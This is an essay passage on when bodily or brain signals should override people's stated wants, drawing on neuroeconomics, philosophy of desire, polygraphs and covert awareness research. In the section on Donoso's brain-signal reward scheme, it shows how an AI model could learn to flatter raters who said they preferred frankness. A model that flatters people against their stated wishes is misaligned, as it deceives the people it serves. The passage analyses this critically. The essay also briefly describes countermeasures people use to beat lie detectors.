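In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) tested whether these values appear in the brain. They scanned 30 people looking at six snacks, six consumer goods, six daily activities and six environmental proposals. Afterwards, participants valued each kind of item in a different way.

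| Item | How participants valued it | Real consequences? | Related to activity in value regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Bids in an auction | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer goods | Choices between pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Daily activities | Ratings of pleasantness | No | Yes |
| Environmental proposals | Yes or no to various increases in their utility bill | No | No |

Participants said they would pay more for the environmental proposals than for the snacks, yet the proposals produced less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Participants had not ignored the proposals, since brain networks associated with attention responded to all four kinds of item.

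The answers may not have been real valuations. Nobody's utility bill was going to rise, so participants may have been expressing approval of nature instead of working out what they would give up for it. Other research on contingent valuation gives some support to this. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds made hardly any difference.

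Khaw's participants gave much the same answers when they saw the same question again, so they were not answering at random. Fifteen people also valued the proposals by bidding and by choosing between them, and their original answers correlated .55 with their bids and .39 with their choices. The ratings of daily activities had no real consequences either, but they were related to activity in the value regions. The lack of consequences is therefore not enough to explain the result, although imagining the pleasure of a walk may be easier than imagining a higher utility bill.

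The other reading is that the signal misses values of this kind. People may want a distant forest to survive without expecting to enjoy it themselves. If the vmPFC responds mainly to benefits that a person expects to experience, it might respond little to even a sincere commitment of this sort. Earlier scanning studies count against this reading because they found value signals for charitable donations, which also benefit other people. But donors in such experiments usually give real money, and a gift to a charity is much simpler than a large environmental policy.

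The result might also reflect a measurement problem. Khaw and colleagues suggest that the brain may have scaled its response to the range of things on offer, leaving differences between the proposals too small for the scanner to detect. Part of the analysis also used only six snacks and six proposals. The average bid correlated .88 with average vmPFC activity across the snacks and .34 across the proposals. With six items, a correlation of .34 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.65 to .90, so this comparison can't show that the relationship was weaker for the proposals.

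Khaw and colleagues also looked at 12 people whose brain activity, averaged over the whole brain, was positively related to their answers. In this group, they found a link between the answers and activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with deliberate control and changes of strategy. These people also took slightly longer to answer. This might mean that they worked out a value through reasoning, but the brain link is weak evidence because the researchers had picked people who already showed a positive relationship and were likely to find one somewhere in their brains.

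Researchers could test the two main readings of the missing signal by attaching consequences to the answers, for example by giving participants money and carrying out one of their decisions about funding a real conservation project. If activity in the value regions then followed their answers, the earlier lack of consequences would be the likely explanation. If people gave up money and the signal was still missing, that would suggest it doesn't reflect everything people value. Until this is tested, the missing signal is not good evidence that people who say they value a national park don't mean it.

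### How to tell the causes apart

Each of the four causes predicts that a different change would reduce the disagreement or explain it.

| Cause | Clearest example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong construct | Genital response during an assault | Ask the person about what the signal measures, as well as about what they want |
| Conflict within the person | Drug cues in someone trying to stop | Ask separately what they feel drawn to and what they want to do |
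| Faulty report | Fear mistaken for attraction | Remove the source of confusion, or any reason to hide the truth |
| Measurement error | Part of the low agreement in women's sexual arousal | Use a better instrument, more readings or a fairer comparison |

In the meta-analysis by Chivers and colleagues, men's reports agreed better with their genital responses when researchers asked about genital sensations (.76) instead of feelings (.66). Women's did not, with agreement of .23 for sensations and .26 for feelings. Asking about feelings therefore can't be the only reason women's reports differ from their genital responses. The better results with other instruments and with directed attention suggest that measurement and awareness also matter.

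Conflict is often the easiest cause to check, because people can usually describe both sides of it. Someone giving up alcohol may say, "I'd love a drink, and I don't want to have one." The craving matches the first half, so a system that recorded only the second half would wrongly find a contradiction.

Faulty reports are harder to identify. In a 1985 study by Patricia Morokoff, women who felt more guilt about sex reported less arousal during an erotic film. They may have been reluctant to admit what they felt, or guilt may have made the film less arousing for them. Measuring genital response could not show which explanation was right, because blood flow can increase without any feeling of arousal. Researchers could instead let some women answer anonymously. If those women reported more arousal than the others, concealment would be the better explanation, and the evidence for it would still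 come from what the women said.

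## Should a bodily signal ever overrule what a person says?

A company whose sensors contradict its customers has to act on something, even if it can't find out why the two disagree. The argument for acting on the signal has three premises:

- What people say about their wants is often mistaken, or merely tactful.
- Bodily signals are harder to fake than words.
- Brain activity contains whatever produces a person's words, and a great deal more.

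If all of this is true, the body may seem the better guide whenever body and words conflict.

### The argument from richer data

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) develops the claim about brain activity in detail and proposes training AI models on brain recordings as well as on text and ratings. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

In this argument, A(t) is everything a person observably does over time, including speaking and writing, and B(t) is the person's brain activity. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so someone who knew B(t) completely could in principle work out A(t). B\*(t) is the part of B(t) that scanners and sensors record. Donoso hypothesizes that B\*(t) includes things that never appear in A(t), such as hesitations, efforts and the alternatives a person considered before choosing a word.

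The ratings that developers use to train chatbots belong to A(t). Donoso suggests recording the raters' brains at the same time, and calls this reinforcement learning from human brain. During training, the model would try to maximise

stated-preference reward + α × valuation signal − β × drift

The stated-preference reward comes from people's ratings. The valuation signal is a number derived from activity in brain regions such as the vmPFC and ventral striatum. Drift is how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and subtracting it stops training from changing the model too much. The weights α and β set how much the valuation signal and drift count.

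Donoso presents brain data as a complement to ratings, but adding the two together still allows the signal to outweigh the rating. Suppose raters prefer a frank answer to a flattering one by 1 point, while their valuation signals are 3 points higher for the flattering answer. If the signal's weight, α, is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.4. If α is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.5, and the model learns to flatter people who said they preferred frankness.

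Nobody has yet tested the method. Donoso cites the EEG-guided image generator by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence, but that experiment did not establish what the EEG contributed.

### How well do the premises hold up?

People can be wrong about why they want something without being wrong that they want it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often picked the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it had mattered. They were probably wrong about why they chose a pair, but they knew which pair they had chosen.

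Errors in what people say also aren't enough to justify acting on the signal, because the signal has errors of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that people answer yes-or-no questions about their wants correctly 90% of the time, and that a decoder is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, 100 cases would divide like this:

| | Decoder right | Decoder wrong |
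|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 27 |
| Person wrong | 7 | 3 |

The decoder and the person disagree in 34 cases, and the person is right in 27 of them, or 79%. The decoder would be the better guide in disagreements only if it were more accurate than the person overall. The experiments on snacks and shopping gave little reason to think that any decoder is.

The result changes if people have a reason to lie. If only 60% of their answers were true, the decoder would be right in 61% of the disagreements. The case for trusting the signal over the answer is therefore strongest when people are hiding something, but it depends heavily on whether they can hide it from the sensor too.

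People can often manipulate their bodily signals. They can't simply decide to stop their palms sweating, but they can make them sweat more. A polygraph, or lie detector, records skin conductance, breathing and blood pressure while an examiner asks about a crime. The examiner also asks comparison questions, such as whether the person has ever lied to a friend, and treats a stronger response to the questions about the crime as a sign of guilt. In a 1994 experiment, Charles Honts and colleagues spent up to half an hour teaching "guilty" volunteers to bite their tongues, press their toes against the floor or count backwards in sevens during the comparison questions. About half of the volunteers beat the test.

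Brain scans have the same weakness. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used fMRI to detect people who were concealing their date of birth. The method identified all of them at first, but only a third once they had learned to make tiny finger or toe movements when they saw certain other dates.

Both experiments taught people how to cheat. Someone glancing at a holiday offer has no reason to cheat, but people would have a reason to learn how if insurers or employers started acting on such readings.

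Donoso's claim that brain activity contains the causes of speech is true of B(t), the activity itself, but a decoder has only B\*(t), the recording. One fMRI voxel covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. Donoso acknowledges that recordings are noisy and differ greatly between people, and that a mental process can't simply be inferred from an active region. So a person's words can contain information that the recording lacks, as they did in the shopping experiment.

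Suppose a future scanner recorded everything. Its record would be like a log of every keystroke made by someone who writes a furious email to a colleague, deletes it and sends a polite one. The log would contain more information than the colleague received, and would correctly show that the writer had been furious. But it would be wrong to conclude that the furious email was the one the writer wanted to send, because the writer considered sending it and decided not to.

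Donoso describes brain data as "automatic and unfiltered", and thinks this makes it more objective than ratings. That may help detect a reaction. But when people filter what they say and do, they are partly deciding which impulses to act on, so a method that removes the filter also removes their decision. Donoso recognises part of this danger, and calls for strong protection of freedom of thought because brain data could predict what people will do before they do it.

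Even a complete record of what causes someone's behaviour wouldn't show which of those causes the person endorses. Working that out requires an account of what it means to endorse a desire.

### Three people with the same craving

The most influential account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand them better, but does not want to act on it.

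Frankfurt is mostly interested in a stronger kind of second-order desire, which he calls a second-order volition. This is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates it with three people who have the same physiological addiction and always end up taking the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates the craving, struggles against it and wants the desire to abstain to win.
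- The wanton addict has no view about which desire should win. ("Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it.)
- The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

A sensor that measured the craving could give the same reading for all three, and a decoder trained on behaviour would correctly predict that each will take the drug. Talking to them would reveal the difference. This is the main argument for relying on what people say, and it fits the earlier findings on addiction and dieting, where signals tracked urges or coming choices whether or not people approved of them.

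The argument holds even if people are sometimes wrong about what they want. Frankfurt accepts that people can want something without knowing it, or sincerely deny wanting it. But he also holds that the unwilling addict, by siding with the desire to abstain, makes that desire "more truly his own". If so, "I want to stop" can be partly a decision as well as a description. A sensor reading might show that the description is false, but it can't contradict the decision, even if the person fails to carry it out.

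Second-order volitions probably also exist somewhere in the brain, so a good enough decoder could in principle detect them. However, the labels used to train it would probably have to come from what people say on reflection. The decoder might then be useful when someone can't answer, but it would have no independent authority to overrule someone who can.

Another difficulty is explaining why a second-order desire should have special authority, since it is only one more desire. In lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Richard Holton asks whether Frankfurt has just moved the problem up a level. A person might have a third-order desire to be rid of the second-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt's answer is that a wholehearted commitment stops this regress, because someone who has made one has no further question about it.

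In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) instead separates desiring something from valuing it. What people most want may not be what finally moves them, so a desire's effect on behaviour can't be the only measure of how much they want something. Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to hit the opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees nothing good in doing this, even apart from the consequences.

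In Watson's view, a person endorses what they judge to be worth doing. The neuroscientists' "value signal" follows choices or ratings instead, so a strong enough urge might produce a strong signal in the squash player's brain for something the player doesn't judge worth doing.

### When endorsement goes wrong

People's considered judgements can also be unreliable. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people repeatedly chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

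If people can easily justify a choice they didn't make, some of their endorsements may also be stories made up afterwards. Frankfurt concedes that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires or form them on a whim.

Other endorsements may come from outside the person. Holton's notes give the example of desires implanted by hypnosis. More commonly, someone has been refused opportunities for so long that they sincerely say they don't want them. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

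Some philosophers argue that a desire can express who a person is even when the person rejects it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck thinks he is being weak, but most readers think his sympathy for Jim shows his character better than the principles he learned from a slave-owning society. Similarly, a gay man whose upbringing taught him to reject his attraction to men may later see the attraction as his own and the rejection as imposed.

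These are good objections to treating every endorsement as final, but they don't support acting on the signal instead. Suppose two people have given up wine, and both their pulses rise when they see a bottle. One gave it up because of liver disease, and the other because a controlling partner insisted. Only the second person's endorsement is suspect, but the readings could be identical. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to learn about their circumstances, ideally by talking to each person alone. What Huck's sympathy reveals about him also depends on what he feels sympathy for, and a fast pulse wouldn't show that.

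It also matters who does the overruling. In the 1960s the Canadian government funded research into a device meant to identify gay people so that they could be removed from government jobs. One method measured how their pupils responded to pictures. It didn't work, partly because the pictures differed in brightness. An accurate device would have been worse, because the government would have used it to overrule what people said about themselves and dismiss them.

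### Economists on brains and preferences

Economists have had a related dispute about whether brain data can reveal preferences. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) that they can't. They used "preference" in the technical sense common among most economists, to mean a ranking of options that describes what a person chooses. On that definition, evidence about preferences has to come from choices.

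Gul and Pesendorfer's example is risk aversion, which economists measure with a number for how much extra a person must expect to gain before accepting a gamble. According to a passage quoted in Noahpinion (2015), an economics blog, no physiological examination could identify this number. If a theory based on brain data predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing those choices. Gul and Pesendorfer think a theory that predicts no new choices adds nothing to economics.

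Gul and Pesendorfer also think it is wrong to use findings about the brain to refute a theory that is only about choices, and they point out that the same mistake would be obvious in reverse. Suppose economists found that drug addicts choose consistently, as if they were maximising something. It would be absurd to conclude that the brain has no separate emotional system, because brain science makes no claim about whether choices are consistent.

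A commentator on the economics site Econlib (2006) found this reply to neuroscience fairly strong but objected to their similar dismissal of psychology. Economic models often assume that people judge probabilities in a certain way, and if experiments show that they don't, calling the experiments "psychology" is not a defense of the models.

Colin Camerer replied to Gul and Pesendorfer with a defence of "mindful economics". Economists once treated companies as black boxes that turned labour and materials into products, and they learned a great deal once they studied what happens inside them. Camerer expects the same from studying the brain. Two theories may explain all existing choices equally well but predict different choices in a new situation. Brain data could help economists decide which theory to trust before anyone has faced that situation.

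Other economists have questioned whether the supposed standard approach is limited to choices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence, because their theories have content that no general method of observing choices could reveal. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily treat some information-processing variables, but not others, as unimportant to economics. Harrison and Ross defend only one of the two research programmes known as neuroeconomics.

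Douglas Bernheim took a middle position on neuroeconomics, criticizing many of the claims made for it without dismissing the field. His earlier work with Antonio Rangel suggests a useful compromise. They describe American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look left, although they know traffic comes from the right. This doesn't mean the visitors want to be run over. Evidence about their attention could justify setting that choice aside, and observers could then learn what the visitors want from choices they make when paying attention.

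This gives evidence from the brain a limited role, since it can disqualify a choice but not replace it. The same approach could work for what people say. If someone agreed to a contract while half asleep, a recording that showed this would be a good reason to ask again when they were awake, but it wouldn't show what their answer should be.

The strict view also gives no support to people who favor words over bodily signals, because it doesn't count what people say as a choice either. Gul and Pesendorfer would describe all three of Frankfurt's addicts as preferring the drug. That may be enough to predict how much of the drug people will buy, but a clinic deciding whom to help would need to know more.

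### Using a scanner to keep people honest

A bodily signal can also influence what people say without replacing it. Krajbich, Camerer, Rangel and colleagues (2009) tested this idea in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*.

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Suppose the residents of a block of flats are considering hiring a security guard. Charging each resident according to how much they value the guard would be fair, but it gives each of them a reason to understate that value and let the others pay. If enough of them do this, they won't hire a guard, even if they would all have been better off with one. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

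An ideal set of rules would have four features:

- The group provides the good exactly when it is worth more to the members in total than it costs.
- Each member does best by being honest, whatever the others do.
- The members' payments exactly cover the cost.
- No member expects to lose by taking part.

In the 1970s, economists proved that no rules can guarantee all four if the only information is what members choose to report. Krajbich and colleagues showed that the proof no longer applies if there is also an independent signal of each member's value, even an unreliable one.

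Ten people each played 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In every round, the first screen showed how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, which was either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). They then reported their value as "high" or "low" and were free to lie. A decoder trained on the person's 49 other rounds estimated the value from their brain's response to the first screen. The researchers later combined the decisions into groups of 5 to 25. If a group's reports added up to more than the good's cost of $5 per member, the group got the good and each member paid a tax.

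Krajbich (2011), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives the basic taxes:

| The person reported | Decoder estimated "high" | Decoder estimated "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

The rules then added or subtracted the same amount for everyone in the group, so that the total matched the cost.

Participants learned that the decoder had been right 60% of the time in an earlier experiment. Someone with a high value who tells the truth then has a 60% chance of paying $1 and a 40% chance of paying $16, for an average payment of $7. If they lie, they have a 60% chance of paying $30 and a 40% chance of receiving $20, for an average payment of $10. Someone with a low value pays nothing on average if they are honest and $10 if they lie. Honesty is therefore cheaper on average for both, even though the decoder is often wrong.

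Participants lied in only 0.5% of the rounds in which they had a high value and 3.5% of those in which they had a low one. The groups obtained 93% of the benefit they could have had if everyone's values had been known from the start. The researchers calculated that groups would have obtained 23% under the best possible rules without a brain signal, but they did not test this on people.

### Why a poor decoder was good enough

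The decoder was right only 56% of the time. With ten participants and a standard error of 4 percentage points, that is compatible with guessing. At 56% accuracy, someone with a high value would save only about 40 cents a round by being honest, and below about 55%, lying would pay better.

None of this affected what participants said, because they received no feedback during the experiment. They could respond only to what they believed about the decoder. When the researchers later asked them to guess its accuracy, with a bonus for being close, the average guess was 64%. A decoder that guessed at random would have made participants just as honest, as long as they didn't know it was guessing.

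The result is also partly due to the instructions. The researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, worked through the sums with them and gave them a quiz. This was reasonable, because they wanted to be sure that any lies were deliberate. But no comparison group received similar instructions without a decoder, so we can't tell how much of the honesty came from the threat of detection and how much from people doing what the researchers had told them was best.

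The assigned values are a more serious limit. Participants had just read on a screen what the good was worth to them, so they could lie about its value but couldn't be mistaken about it, or torn between an urge and a principle. The decoder may also have detected little more than which number the person was reading. Residents who want a security guard have no assigned value, so researchers would have no correct answers with which to train the decoder.

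Krajbich later proved that even a slightly informative signal is enough in theory, provided that people can't manipulate it. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil size or facial muscle activity might work. But weak signals require large penalties. Suppose someone could gain $10 by lying, and the only deterrent is a fine whenever the report and the decoder disagree. If the decoder's accuracy is *p*, lying raises the chance of a fine from 1 − *p* to *p*, so the fine must be at least $10 / (2*p* − 1).

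| Decoder's accuracy | Smallest fine that removes the gain from lying | Honest people who pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.50 | 10% |
| 60% | $50 | 40% |
| 51% | $500 | 49% |

The rules can return the money so that honest people lose nothing on average, but a person whom the decoder misreads can still lose money. In the experiment, an honest person with a low value could owe a basic tax of $30 for something worth at most $2 to them. Participants received their average result over 50 rounds, which evened out most of the bad luck, but residents hiring a guard would have only one round.

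### What lie detectors add

People become more candid when they think a machine can detect lies. In the "bogus pipeline" method, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, researchers connect people to a fake device that supposedly measures their true attitudes. In an early experiment, white American students described Black Americans more negatively when connected to the device than on an ordinary questionnaire. In a 1993 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Neal Roese and David Jamieson found that the method generally reduces answers designed to make a good impression.

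In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident much better than chance, though far from perfectly, in people who haven't learned how to beat the test. It also found that the research was generally of low quality.

The council also showed what would happen if an employer screened staff with such a test. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a fairly accurate test is set to catch 8 of them. About 1,598 innocent employees would also fail. The likelihood ratio is about 5, which is better than for most of the signals covered so far, but only one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy.

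An employer who dismissed everyone who failed would therefore be wrong almost every time. Using a failed test as a reason to investigate would do less harm. The council accepted that polygraphs may deter wrongdoing and prompt admissions, but noted that these effects depend on people believing that the tests work and don't show that the readings are accurate.

That belief can also lead people to distrust their own memories. In 1973 police in Connecticut questioned 18-year-old Peter Reilly about the murder of his mother. They told him he had failed a polygraph test and that the machine could read his mind. Reilly had said he was innocent, but he began to wonder whether he had killed her and forgotten it, and he signed a confession. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the case collapsed after evidence emerged that he had been elsewhere.

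Police who exaggerate a machine's accuracy give people a reason to say whatever the machine supposedly shows, whether or not it is true. The scanner experiment avoided this danger because the researchers truthfully told participants that the decoder was often wrong, but still made it in their interest to answer honestly.

### Overrule, ask, break ties or ignore

Letting a bodily signal overrule what a person says makes most sense when the statement is about their body. A driver may sincerely say that they are sober, and a breath test can show that they aren't. The test contradicts the driver's claim about alcohol but doesn't show what they want, although the police can still stop them from driving.

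Overruling what a person says they want would require a decoder that is more accurate than the person about the same thing. A decoder could be more accurate about some predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse, but even a correct prediction wouldn't cancel the patient's request for help quitting. No decoder has proved more accurate than people about what they endorse, and it is hard to see how one could while its labels come from what people say.

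When a signal disagrees with what a person says, asking again is usually better than overruling them. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the person was wrong in 7 of the 34 cases where the decoder disagreed with them (21%), but in only 3 of the 66 where it agreed (5%). A disagreement is therefore a reasonable cue to check, even though the person is still probably right. Donoso similarly suggests giving a rating less weight when brain signals indicate low confidence.

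However, 27 of the 34 questions would go to people who had answered correctly the first time. Companies should therefore ask such questions only before decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a non-refundable booking.

The wording matters too. In a 1966 experiment by Stuart Valins, men looked at pictures of women while listening to a recording they believed was their own heartbeat. They later rated the women as more attractive if the "heartbeat" had changed during the picture. A message such as "Your pulse suggests you'd love this holiday" might therefore help create the desire it describes. "Would you like more time to decide?" is safer. If the person gives the same answer again, the company should accept it, because asking until the answer changes is also a way of overruling the person.

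Breaking ties is the easiest use of bodily signals to defend. If a traveller says that either of two hotels would be fine, a signal that is right 60% of the time is better than tossing a coin, and a mistake would do little harm. But decoders tend to be least accurate when people like the options about equally, as the experiment by Levy and colleagues suggested. The benefit would often be too small to justify a sensor, and the traveller may have meant that someone else should choose without reading their pulse.

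In other cases it is right to ignore the signal. A physical sexual response has no bearing on whether someone has consented, so it should never prompt a second request. A signal that barely tracks what it is supposed to measure, such as the watch's stress score, doesn't justify a question either. Ignoring a signal will sometimes be a mistake, since some people who turn down the holiday would have been glad they went. But they can still change their minds and book it, while someone whose "no" is overruled has no other way to refuse.

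## What can be learned from people who cannot speak?

The people in the earlier examples could all say what they wanted, even if their bodily signals seemed to suggest otherwise. Newborns and many people with advanced dementia or a severe brain injury can't. Bodily signals may be most useful for these people, but nobody can check the readings by asking them.

Suppose a nurse wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain. The nurse could ask the patient to imagine playing tennis if the answer is yes, and use a scanner to look for the resulting brain activity. The patient would be communicating deliberately, as in speech, and could refuse to answer or lie. The nurse could instead ask nothing and look for brain activity like that of other people in pain. That activity would be involuntary, and someone else would have to interpret it.

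The same instrument can record either deliberate responses or involuntary reactions. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes SeeMe, software that looks for facial movements too small for a doctor to notice. A tiny smile on request is deliberate, whereas a grimace during an injection may be a reflex. The EEG-steered image generator, which its designers proposed for people with paralysis, used involuntary reactions to pictures.

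### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a traffic accident. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state (which many doctors now call "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome"), in which patients have periods of wakefulness but show no awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care, notes in the review *Can she hear me?* that her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers. Imagining tennis activated a region involved in planning movement, and imagining her home activated regions that help people find their way.

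Lionel Naccache, a neurologist, objected that the woman had relatively little brain damage, so she might not be typical of vegetative patients, The Psychologist reported. He also asked why she didn't move if she was conscious, since the injury had spared her motor pathways. Other critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger the activity automatically. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) presented further data against an automatic response. The activity had also lasted 30 seconds at a time, until she heard an instruction to rest, which would be surprising for a reflex set off by one word.

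In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues turned the method into a way for patients to answer questions. They tested 54 patients with severely impaired consciousness, and five could change their brain activity on request. One of them, a man in his twenties, then tried to answer six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He imagined playing tennis for one answer and walking through familiar places for the other. His scans showed the right answer to five questions and no clear answer to the sixth.

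If the scans had produced "yes" or "no" at random, all five answers would have been right about 3% of the time, so the correct answers are good evidence that he understood the questions. He had entered the study with a diagnosis of vegetative state. More careful examination later found slight signs of awareness, but doctors still couldn't communicate with him at the bedside.

### How common is hidden awareness?

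Researchers usually call this condition cognitive motor dissociation, although an international expert panel preferred "covert awareness" in *Consensus on covert awareness*. The largest study, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed responses to instructions on fMRI or EEG.

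Doctors had diagnosed 140 of the 241 patients as unconscious, and this was true of 28 of them, or 20%. The other 101 already showed some signs of awareness, such as following objects with their eyes, so the figure of one in four that people sometimes quote for "vegetative" patients is the rate for both groups combined.

The true rate in hospitals and nursing homes is uncertain. The patients were not a random sample, and those with long-standing injuries had survived and reached a specialist centre. Rates at the six centres ranged from 2% to 45%. Rates also varied with the number of tests. Of the patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 46% responded on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. A second test gives an aware patient another chance to respond but also increases the risk of a false positive.

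More recent work has tested patients much sooner after their injuries. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes an experiment at Columbia University with 41 unresponsive patients who had entered hospital a few days earlier. A recorded voice asked them to change the pitch of a beeping tone by trying to open and close their hands, and a computer adjusted the tone using their EEG. After brief training, about one in three could control the tone, including every patient in whom a separate test had found hidden awareness.

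Earlier research by the same team also suggests an answer to Naccache's question about movement. In these patients, communication between the brain regions used for thought and those that control muscles seems to fail, so an intention to move may never reach the muscles.

### Missed patients and false alarms

Tests for hidden awareness miss many people who are aware. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, and found a response on fMRI or EEG in only 43 (38%). The centres' earlier studies had missed some healthy volunteers too, with detection rates between 70% and 100%. Imagining an action for several minutes takes memory and concentration, and patients' alertness varies from hour to hour. Hawkins describes a patient who failed such a test but later recovered and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

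False alarms are harder to count because nobody knows which unresponsive patients are unaware. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking EEG recordings from patients who had received no instructions and analysing them as though the patients had been given commands. None of the patients could have been following a command, so every positive result was false.

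When ten published analyses were rebuilt, seven gave false alarms for no more than 7% of 974 patients, and the other three for 14%, 22% and 23%. Repeating a test until it succeeds makes false alarms much more common. With one of the methods, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Suppose doctors think a patient has a 50% chance of being aware, and a test detects 38% of aware patients.

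| Share of unaware patients who test positive | Chance of awareness after a positive result | Chance of awareness after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 39% |
| 23% | 62% | 45% |

A positive result can be strong evidence that a person is conscious if the analysis rarely gives false alarms. A negative result is weak evidence either way, so treating it as proof that the person is not conscious would be a serious mistake. These results can affect whether doctors and families continue life support.

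The problem could be fixed in at least one analysis, which had treated overlapping data from the same command as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false alarms fell from 23% to less than 1% in new patients, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements.

Professional guidelines reflect the uncertainty. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, by du Bois and colleagues (2026), notes that Britain's Royal College of Physicians still recommends assessing patients by their behaviour. The American and European academies of neurology accept the use of scans and EEG under certain conditions.

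### From following an instruction to answering a question

Answering a question can be much harder for a patient than following an instruction, because it requires two signals that a decoder can tell apart, while following an instruction only requires doing something that differs from resting. Gorenshtein and colleagues' corrected analysis distinguished imagined movement from rest in nearly every session, but it distinguished left-hand from right-hand imagery in only about 4% of 47 people with recent strokes.

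Researchers usually check a decoder by asking questions whose answers they already know. Du Bois and colleagues had patients answer by imagining one of two movements. They asked each question in two versions, for example one with the patient's real name and one with a false name, so a decoder that always produced "yes" would score 50%.

Twenty-eight of the 42 patients reached this stage, including six of the 14 diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. The decoder was right 76–78% of the time on average for patients with impaired consciousness, and more than 80% for those with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed.

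These figures are probably too high. Accuracy was between 54% and 65.5% even in the baseline periods, when it should have been about 50%. The researchers also measured accuracy at its peak, which would tend to inflate it. The rule for admitting patients to training was one of three that Gorenshtein and colleagues found gave many false alarms, although their version differed in several details. When they added a stricter test against chance, false alarms fell from 22% to about 2%.

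An earlier case shows what can happen if such checks fail. In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that four people with complete locked-in syndrome, who could no longer even move their eyes, had answered questions through fNIRS. Some apparently replied "yes" repeatedly to statements about enjoying life. Another researcher could not reproduce the analysis, Germany's main research funder found scientific misconduct, and the journal retracted the paper in 2019. The answers had comforted families and might have influenced decisions about ventilators.

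Free communication is more convincing than yes-or-no answers because patients can express things that nobody suggested. In 2022 Chaudhary and colleagues described a completely locked-in man who learned to control a tone using electrodes implanted in his brain, and used the tone to select letters. He asked for particular soups and for his mother to massage his head. A faulty decoder might produce the right "yes" by luck, but it would almost never produce a sensible request in German. The Columbia patients also controlled a tone, but they have not yet used it to answer questions.

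### Can a "yes" count as a decision?

Doctors generally consider people able to decide about treatment if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. A decoder helps only with communication. Someone might use one to correctly confirm their father's name without understanding what would happen if a ventilator were switched off.

Asking the same question several times can correct the decoder's mistakes. If each answer has a 77% chance of being decoded correctly, the majority of five answers would be correct about 92% of the time, and the majority of nine about 97%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be if the patient is falling asleep. A patient who has misunderstood the question may also give the same answer every time, and repetition can't correct that.

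Rewording the question is a better test of understanding. A patient who answers "yes" to "Do you want to continue this treatment?" should answer "no" to "Do you want to stop it?" Doctors could also ask about the likely consequences, mix in questions with known answers, and try again on another day. They shouldn't count a lack of response as a "no", since the patient may just be tired.

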